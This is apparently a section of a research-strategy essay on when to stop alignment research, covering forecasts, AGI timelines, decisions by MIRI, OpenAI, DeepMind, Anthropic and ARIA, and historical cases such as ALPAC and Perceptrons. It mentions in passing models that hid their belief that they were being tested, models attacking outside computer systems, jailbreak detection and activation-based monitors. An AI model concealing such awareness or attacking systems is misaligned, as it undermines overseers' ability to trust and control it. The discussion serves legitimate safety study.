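Forecasting platforms ask more precise questions, with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, asked Metaculus users whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved superintelligence alignment. The question opened in July 2023, the month OpenAI set its four-year goal. In June 2026 the forecast, from 218 forecasters, was 1%, the same as in September 2025.

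This is good evidence that OpenAI will miss its target, but much weaker evidence about whether alignment will be solved. The question would resolve "yes" if OpenAI announced a solution that didn't work, and "no" if Anthropic or a university found a real one. A play-money market with a later deadline, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, stood at 21% in September 2025. It has the same weakness, because it requires OpenAI to say before 2030 that it already has the necessary techniques, which the company could do without any progress in research.

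Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* does not rely on a company's claims, and in November 2025 its 212 forecasters gave a median chance of 1% that the control problem would be solved before "weak" AGI. But AI could reach weak AGI years before superintelligence, so the forecast is little evidence of whether researchers will solve the problem before superintelligence arrives.

The most useful forecast is probably Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), which estimates how many will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. It began at 23.6% in January 2025 with 14 forecasters and reached 40.6% that September with 35. By June 2026 it had fallen to 19.8%, with only two more forecasters. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few active users can change the figure substantially. Leike became more hopeful during this decline,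 which suggests that these forecasters were not simply following the improvement in audits.

A forecast of about 20% means that forecasters expect about a fifth of the experts to be satisfied, not that alignment has a 20% chance of being solved. Someone could be sure of that survey result and still think success likely, because the survey would take place four years before the safety leaders' median date for AGI. "Sufficient" is also ambiguous, since techniques might be good enough for the models of 2029 but not for superintelligence.

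Another Metaculus question, on whether a leading AI lab will have no internal safety team, is relevant to whether companies will give up on alignment. It has already resolved "yes" for 2026. In June 2026, 41 forecasters put the probability at 28% for 2030 and 20% for 2036.

To decide whether to stop, a funder needs to compare the chance of success with its money to the chance without it, and none of these questions quite provides that comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

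### Whether people who underestimated AI also misjudge alignment

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd evaluated 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

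The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI had solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, by November 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, but most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

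Forecasters who underestimate AI progress could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about alignment, because faster progress leaves researchers less time but could also let AI do more of the research. In the log-uniform example, a four-year deadline with effort doubling every year gave slightly better odds than a ten-year deadline with effort growing 25% a year.

Underestimating AI can make people too pessimistic about alignment research or too optimistic about the time left for it, and which error is larger probably depends on how well people can measure the work. Forecasters underestimated AI most in mathematics, where it can check its answers and try again. Alignment faults that have benchmarks are similar, and Leike's memo about them proved too pessimistic for much the same reason. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a superintelligence is safe. People who underestimated AI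 have therefore probably been too pessimistic about fixing measurable faults and too optimistic about how much time remains for the rest. For aligned superintelligence, overestimating the time left seems to be the more important error.

### How much research time is left

About 73% of the safety leaders give at least a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, which would leave less than a decade to solve alignment. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives similar dates for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

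| Who | When asked | Milestone | Even odds by | Years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders (median) | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 | 7 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 8 |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation could be automated | 2098 | 72 |

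The researchers' dates are probably too late, because they answered before the progress that Todd describes. Over eight years, their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task had already moved from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio notes that the sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

Researchers in a newer poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% also said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, which would make the date hard to predict.

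The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become slightly shorter. Its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), has a more dramatic title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But even the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, was very uncertain in January 2026, when he gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195.

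The time between AGI and superintelligence could also be valuable if AI systems spent it on alignment research. Even without that time, a short median forecast for AGI is a poor reason to drop slow work. On Alexander's figures, a research programme that needed 15 more years would have a 25% to 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrived.

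## Alignment programmes that were stopped or redirected

In 2020 MIRI decided that a slow research programme was no longer worth continuing and stopped it. Since then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a British government agency have also ended or redirected alignment work. Their reasons differed, and failed research was only one of them.

### MIRI's failed programme of 2017

MIRI had changed direction several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2013 it began to focus on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and act.

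The 2017 programme was more of an engineering project. Developers make today's AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody fully understands the resulting system. MIRI hoped to find a different basis for powerful AI, with reasoning that people could follow from the start. It kept most of the work secret and does not seem to have decided in advance what result or date would end it.

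By late 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In a statement published a year later, Nate Soares, then its executive director, said the project had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The cause matters to anyone thinking of trying again, since a better team could fix bad execution but not a bad theory.

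Soares stopped without settling this because of the deadline. He argued that if work is going slowly enough, researchers are better off giving up and starting something with a real chance of finishing before AGI. This could be true even of a promising programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old programme has a 40% chance of working but needs 15 more years, and there is a 25% chance that AGI takes longer than that. Its chance of working in time is 10%. A new project has a 15% chance of working but needs only five years, and there is an 80% chance that AGI takes longer. Its chance of working in time is 12%, so it is the better choice. Soares published no estimates like these, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

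MIRI had no new project of this kind ready. Its leaders were just as pessimistic about most other people's proposals, and they spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others moved to new experiments. Funders had already given more than $6 million that year, and MIRI put off its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. Several smaller research projects continued. For example, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI that year.

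MIRI's decision to drop its 2017 programme looks right in hindsight. The programme could have succeeded only if the first AGI had been built on MIRI's foundations. Six years later, the leading systems still come from gradient descent, so a rival method would have had to overtake the whole industry. But because the research was secret, nobody outside MIRI can judge whether the ideas were good.

### MIRI's turn to policy

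MIRI's second decision was much broader, because it concerned the whole field of alignment research. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that most researchers were not working on the central problem.

In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further breakthroughs. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Politicians and the public had also become much more willing to discuss extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling reducing that risk a global priority, and Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability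 of doomsday.

MIRI wrote that its new plan, policy efforts, was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Under the model of unknown difficulty, this is the right comparison to make. But MIRI gave no figures for either option, so the comparison rested on its leaders' judgement.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work, especially on safety standards and how to measure compliance with them. Over the next one to three years, she also expected persuading AI companies and scientists to achieve more than new regulation.

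One reader of the announcement replied that the field had barely tried. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them thought about the problem in similar ways. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. Their lack of progress was poor evidence that the problem was insoluble. The reader thought that people might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps through a sudden conceptual advance.

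Both sides think that hardly anyone has worked on the hard part of alignment. MIRI takes this as a reason for pessimism, but on the model of unknown difficulty it is partly a reason for hope. If 20 people had each spent five years on original approaches, the total would be 100 person-years, and 180 more people could increase it tenfold in another five years. But original thinkers may be hard to recruit in such numbers, and if all 180 learned the subject from the first 20, they might share the same mistakes.

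Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, recalled that in 2011 he had thought MIRI overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and he now suspected it was overconfident about how difficult alignment is. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and considered that more than enough to justify a pause in AI development. So someone could support MIRI's policy goal without accepting its reason for leaving research.

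Yudkowsky and Soares hold a more radical view, which the announcement also put in a footnote. They think people at current levels of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all, and that humanity should first make some people much more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to them. This would postpone alignment research rather than end it. It depends on stopping AI development for long enough, which is why MIRI wants an international halt. Commenters disagreed about how long enhancement would take. One expected selecting embryos for intelligence to take decades or generations, whereas MIRI's researchers expected AGI in nine years. Someone replied that MIRI was unlikely to work on enhancement itself, so others would have to.

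By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was expanding its communications staff and a technical governance team, while still supporting some research. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year, down from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, and expected its $16 million in reserves to last just over two years. It did not know how many of its alignment research donors would fund advocacy.

The effect on morale is harder to measure. One commenter thought MIRI's decision had probably done harm by demoralising young people who might have solved the problem. Another, who had also found it demoralising, replied that organisations should do what they think works rather than continue hopeless work to encourage others. That seems right, provided the organisation makes clear how much of its judgement rests on evidence that others can check.

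It is too early to say whether MIRI's 2024 decision was right. A commenter warned at the time that if alignment appeared to improve in the next few years, MIRI would lose credibility even if the improvement was superficial. The 2025 audits showed that kind of improvement. But MIRI's prediction was about systems smarter than people, which those audits could not test, so it has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

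### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment had the most definite target of these programmes. In July 2023, OpenAI set the team a four-year goal and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said the pledge was probably more than humanity had ever spent on alignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

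OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Leike and Sutskever left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed for some time with the company's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

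This reflected the organisation's priorities much more than the merits of the research. No milestone was due yet, and OpenAI did not announce that the approach had failed. Leike, now at Anthropic, still defends the plan, and in 2026 Wen and colleagues tested Claude agents on a problem that the Superalignment team had posed in 2023. OpenAI's leaders might have protected the team if they had expected it to succeed, but a company can also neglect research it believes in, because new products bring in money sooner.

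The pledge was difficult to enforce because OpenAI promised the computing over four years but published no schedule. Ten months in, it could still have said that most of the computing was to come. The research target had a similar weakness, because it was set for 2027 and nobody could use it to judge in 2024 whether the team was on course. If OpenAI had closed the team because the research looked hopeless, the results of 2026 would suggest that it acted too early. As it was, the main loss was a group of people who had just learned to work together on the problem.

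### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's case is closer to how stopping is supposed to work, because researchers tested sparse autoencoders, for a while the most popular tool in interpretability, and acted on the result. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item would stand for one concept, so that they could identify the concepts a model was using. After early successes in 2023, tens of millions of dollars went into the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

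Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts, so researchers could not check the dictionaries against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at DeepMind, looked for a practical test and published the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help to expose deception, they should already allow people to do something new. They chose to test them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They would have considered the autoencoders a success if they had beaten the standard method, or had come close to it while working in a different way.

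The standard method, a linear probe, learns how much weight to give each number in the activations. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used one dictionary item could not fit its training examples. A detector that used about 20 items could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

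The team found this disheartening but would not have changed direction over one experiment. Other groups were also getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods did about as well even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting faulty datasets. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat simpler methods.

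The researchers therefore put most basic research on autoencoders aside and kept the existing ones as a tool. They moved to other interpretability work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They said they might return if they saw an especially important and workable idea or significant progress on the tool's main flaws. Few of the other organisations did anything similar.

The change soon went beyond one tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, by December 2025, the team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems that stand directly in the way of making AGI go well, using regular experiments to measure progress. In a talk the day after its publication, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

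Later evidence supports the move away from autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, because the true features of real models are unknown. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but DeepMind's results had hinted at this kind of failure.

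The original test did favor the probes in one way. A probe is trained on labelled examples of what it has to find, whereas autoencoders were attractive largely because they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden aim. The one clear success in DeepMind's experiment was of this kind. The autoencoders helped the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, which a detector could have relied on instead of the harmful content. Still, the team thought it could have found these differences without autoencoders, given more time. The case for dropping the tool is therefore strong, but these experiments provide much less evidence about whether complete reverse-engineering is possible by some other method.

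### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It had mainly pursued a long-term plan to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team does not seem to have said beforehand what would prompt this change.

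Part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's workings had proved difficult to produce. The need for quicker results had also grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, such as its models' attacks on outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model believed when it acted.

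*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a promising alternative. One copy of a model is trained to describe activations in ordinary words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to contain real information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Kantamneni had also led the 2025 study that found little use for sparse autoencoders, and so had changed methods while still working on the same problem. Lindsey reports that monitors at Anthropic are now based on tools that translate activations into text, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

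Lindsey published this on 3 December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the change was right. The immediate work is clearly useful. But two of the best-known interpretability teams have now left the same long-term goal within about a year of each other. The risk is that the field as a whole abandons the goal too early, even though each team could be making a sensible choice for itself. If people turn out to need a full understanding of a model before they can trust a superintelligence, and this takes ten years of work, fewer people will have started on it.

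### ARIA's cancelled grant

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme because AI was improving too fast. The £59 million programme began in 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. The safety guarantees would be based on mathematical models of the world. ARIA planned to have a proof of concept in one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, by the end of the programme (The Next Web, 2024).

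Nearly a third of the programme's money, £18 million, was meant for one organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals over three and a half months and set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the final applications (ARIA, 2025). Shortly before the deadline, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon.

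Dalrymple already thought ARIA's competition would probably have no winner, but he recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had not occurred to him that they could stop it until the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. They had reasonable evidence for the decision, since the last four or five leading models had all exceeded Dalrymple's expectations. But without that conversation the competition might have run its course, and the applicants would have benefited from an earlier decision.

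ARIA moved the £18 million to the part of the same programme that builds open-source tools for proving that software and other systems behave as specified. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann gives a second reason for the change. The original plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should only be released through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement had become less likely. Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, wants the programme to make society more resilient instead.

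ARIA also dropped a planned second round of application projects in areas such as energy and transport and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish as scheduled. To explain the change, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Cancelling the grant looks right so far. A year later, Anthropic used Claude, a general-purpose model, to produce security proofs for open-source libraries, which is close to what Dalrymple had predicted. It is less clear whether the programme is still pursuing its original aim. ARIA says that the core mission is the same, but proving that a program resists attack is different from keeping a powerful AI within safe limits. Ammann acknowledges that the new plan still depends on alignment, because how much people can rely on AI to write proofs depends partly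 on how trustworthy the AI is. She lists as an open question whether the leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Fixed in advance | Main reason | What happened to people and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020 | Nothing public | Research too slow for the deadline | Some staff left, others changed projects |
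| MIRI, 2024 | Nothing public | Too little time for research, more hope in policy | Most new effort went to policy and communications |
| OpenAI, 2024 | A four-year target | Conflict over priorities and resources | Some staff changed teams, others left |
| DeepMind, 2025 | A test and a rough standard of success | Simpler methods worked better | The team moved to other interpretability work |
| ARIA, 2025–26 | An end date for the whole programme | AI progress made the planned work unnecessary | £18 million went to other parts of the programme |
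| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing public | Slow progress and urgent safety needs | The team moved to nearer-term interpretability work |

None of these organisations seems to have had a written rule for which result, by which date, would end the work. DeepMind came closest, but its team set no numerical threshold and waited for other groups' results before acting. OpenAI had a date and a goal but no plan for what to do if the team fell behind.

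Only MIRI's first decision and DeepMind's were based mainly on how the research was going. Disappointing technical results also contributed to MIRI's second decision and Anthropic's, alongside new opportunities or needs. ARIA stopped because other people's progress had overtaken its plan, and OpenAI's team ended for organisational reasons. A rule based only on research results would therefore not have covered several of the reasons these programmes ended.

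DeepMind and Anthropic kept their teams on alignment, while OpenAI, and MIRI in 2020, kept some of their researchers on it. ARIA kept its money in safety work, though much of this is now about secure software. MIRI's second decision was the only one that moved most of an organisation's effort away from technical work. When an approach was dropped, the field usually lost that approach and some accumulated knowledge, but kept most of the people.

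Several of these decisions also moved effort towards quicker results, which is sensible if AGI is close. But if AGI takes 15 or 20 years, many organisations will have dropped their slow projects at the same time and for the same reason. A funder who thinks the longer timeline is fairly likely could do more good by supporting the slow work that others have left.

Six decisions by five organisations are too few to estimate a rate of success or failure. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves, which explained their decisions afterwards, when they had reasons to make the changes look deliberate. MIRI needed donors for its new work, and a company or government agency would rather announce a new direction than a failure. The account of OpenAI's broken pledge came from unnamed insiders, who may have had grievances. Nobody continued the abandoned programmes at full strength,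 so the results of stopping them can't be compared with the results of continuing.

The sample is also biased towards organisations that were willing to stop. A team that continues for years without progress has no decision to announce, so these cases cannot show how often this happens.

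## What other fields show about stopping too early or too late

Most of the decisions by MIRI, DeepMind and the others are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out. Some comparable decisions in other fields are more than 50 years old, so historians can compare what the critics predicted with what happened. The best-known examples of stopping too early come from AI research itself, though they are less clear-cut than commonly believed.

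### Machine translation after 1966

In the decade to 1966, US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work, mostly in the hope of reading Russian science. The estimate is from *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee the National Academy of Sciences set up to advise the agencies. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the figure for US machine translation research nearer $12–13 million, because the $20 million included work on computer equipment and linguistics.

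ALPAC had good evidence that the funding had achieved little. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Once the US Air Force had paid people to correct the output, its machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while contractors charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

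The committee also explained why people had expected more. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a system on simple, selected sentences, and its output was more readable than other systems' translations of ordinary scientific text ten years later. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair because the researchers had built the 1954 system for exactly those sentences, but that is also why the demonstration had misled people. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they extrapolate from small models to large ones.

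ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, for its own sake. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5–3 million a year on four or five research centres. He wrote this because people feared that the report, read on its own, would end support for linguistics as well as translation.

Readers mostly remembered the negative half of the ALPAC report. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and researchers long kept quiet about their interest in it. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had projects. Some of the decline came before the report, since the Georgetown project received no funding after 1963. A group at the University of Texas carried on until 1975, research continued in Europe and Japan, and by 1977 Canada was using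 a machine to translate weather forecasts into French. ALPAC had considered only what US agencies needed, so it missed customers elsewhere.

Machine translation eventually worked because researchers changed the method. Most early systems used dictionaries and rules that people wrote by hand. Around 1990 a group at IBM instead had a computer learn from the English and French records of Canada's parliament by estimating which words and phrases tended to correspond. Neural networks replaced this approach in the 2010s, and the Transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper about translation.

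ALPAC was therefore right about the systems it examined and the near future. Another ten years of hand-written rules would probably not have produced good translations, and in 1966 researchers had neither the computing power nor the digital text that later methods needed. The mistake was to let a judgement about one method and one customer discredit the goal. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, had correctly told the committee that machine translation served no useful purpose at present but would one day be feasible, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon.

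### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Neural networks are a better example of researchers giving up too early, because researchers later succeeded with much the same idea. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot do some very simple tasks.

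One of these is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It has to answer "no" when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. If each input alone is enough to cross the threshold, both together must cross it too, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes". Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but nobody at the time had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert expected these larger networks to fail, but they had no proof and called their view an intuitive judgement.

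Many people nevertheless concluded that the whole approach was worthless. Olazaran (1991) argues in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the proofs did not require this conclusion. It prevailed because the rival approach, symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, already had the support of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the best access to computers. Papert later gave a similar account as a fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In the tale, artificial intelligence is a jealous sister who wants DARPA's money for herself and sends two huntsmen, Papert and Minsky, to kill her rival.

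The book was only one cause of the collapse. Two of the leading groups had already left the field, largely because they couldn't train networks with several layers. Congress then passed the Mansfield amendment, which restricted the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work with direct military relevance. A colleague recalled that Rosenblatt had been receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that within a few years the money "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in 1971. A few researchers carried on through the 1970s, many of them in Europe and closer to psychology or neuroscience than to AI.

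Neural networks returned in the 1980s because researchers had found a way to train several layers. The method, back-propagation, works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts all the connections. It made small networks useful, but large ones needed much faster computers. Olazaran cites a 1987 estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that simulating the brain would take about 100,000 times the power of the largest general-purpose computer, and that the cost of this much power would not fall to $3 million until about 2015. Neural networks began to dominate AI after one won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

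A reader commenting on the forum essay *The perceptron controversy* argues that hardware would have made neural networks unaffordable 20 years earlier anyway. This is probably true of anything resembling today's systems, but back-propagation itself did not need an expensive computer. Paul Werbos described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and few people noticed. A modest budget in the 1970s might have brought the method into use ten years sooner, while a very large one would mostly have bought machines that were too slow. The damage came from cutting a promising line of work almost to nothing when there was a good case for continuing it on a small scale.

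### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid flow, to assess AI as an outsider. His survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), alongside comments from other scientists. Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and "building robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw respectable progress in the first two but found the third deeply disappointing, so he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

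Lighthill attributed much of the disappointment to the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program that considers 30 options at each of ten steps has about 590 trillion sequences to search. Programs had succeeded only where people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, as in a system that worked out chemical structures from laboratory data. Researchers who hoped for general methods had made little progress in 25 years.

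This was a fair description of AI in 1972, and for another decade the most successful commercial systems depended on knowledge that experts had written down. Lighthill's forecasts were less reliable. He called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and thought recognising handwriting was completely out of reach. By the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

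The report led to a loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent inquiry at the start, and that Lighthill spent 39 days on it. Roger Needham, one of the scientists who commented on the report, basically agreed with it, but in 1982 he and a colleague recommended a significant upgrade of AI at Edinburgh, one of the main groups the report had harmed. Lighthill wrote that year that his report had greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish. People who recommend stopping research are poor judges of whether they were right, like the organisations that explained their own changes of direction.

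### Why these cases can't give a rate of error

Neural networks are famous because they came back, but nobody writes the history of an idea that would have worked if someone had continued, because nobody knows which ideas those are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that funders close 100 programmes, of which 90 were hopeless and ten would have succeeded, and that stubborn researchers later revive three of the ten. Someone who knows only about those three will think that closing a programme is usually a mistake, although the funders were right 90% of the time. Counting only proven mistakes is also misleading, because it misses the other seven programmes that would have succeeded.

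Cases like these can therefore show how a mistake happens but not how often. They are also weak evidence that critics of alignment research are wrong, since people who dismissed neural networks were mistaken but those who dismissed perpetual motion machines were right.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Stopping too late is easier to document because it leaves a record of spending. In 1946 the US Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could have stayed in the air for days. Two years later, a panel of scientists at MIT, known as the Lexington Project, concluded that nuclear flight was probably feasible but would take about 15 years and cost at least $1 billion.

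The main difficulty was weight, because a reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew and an aircraft has to be light. In 1953 the government cancelled the Air Force's planned nuclear-powered test aircraft, but work on the reactors continued, with strong support in Congress. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber flew 47 times with a working reactor on board, though the reactor did not drive the plane. In 1956 engineers ran a jet engine on nuclear heat on the ground. In December 1958, the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear bomber. The report was false, but supporters of the American project used it to argue for more money.

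By then the aircraft was losing its purpose. In January 1957, three B-52 bombers flew around the world without landing by refuelling in the air, and by the end of 1959 the United States had long-range missiles on alert. President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961. He told Congress that it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect.

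The programme had cost about as much and run for almost as long as the Lexington Project predicted, so checking for overruns would not have revealed the problem. A better warning was that other people had found easier ways to do the same job. ARIA cancelled its grant in response to a similar warning.

A long record of missed goals does not show that a research programme will fail. The National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory in California, was supposed to produce more energy from a fusion reaction than its laser delivered to the target by September 2012. It failed, and the US Department of Energy questioned in a 2016 review whether the facility could ever do it in its existing form. In December 2022 it succeeded, producing 3.15 megajoules after the laser delivered 2.05. Cancelling the research in 2016 would have looked sensible, and most people would never have known it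 was a mistake. The laboratory kept its funding partly because the experiments also helped maintain nuclear weapons. Alignment research has a similar advantage when it produces methods that improve today's models.

### Why people keep going

Organisations have political reasons to persist, but individuals also find it hard to abandon something they chose. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking 240 business students to play a company executive dividing research money between two divisions. Half chose which division would get $10 million, while the others read that a previous executive had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million.

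| Who made the first choice | Later results | Average given to the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Good | $9.2 million |
| The student | Bad | $13.1 million |
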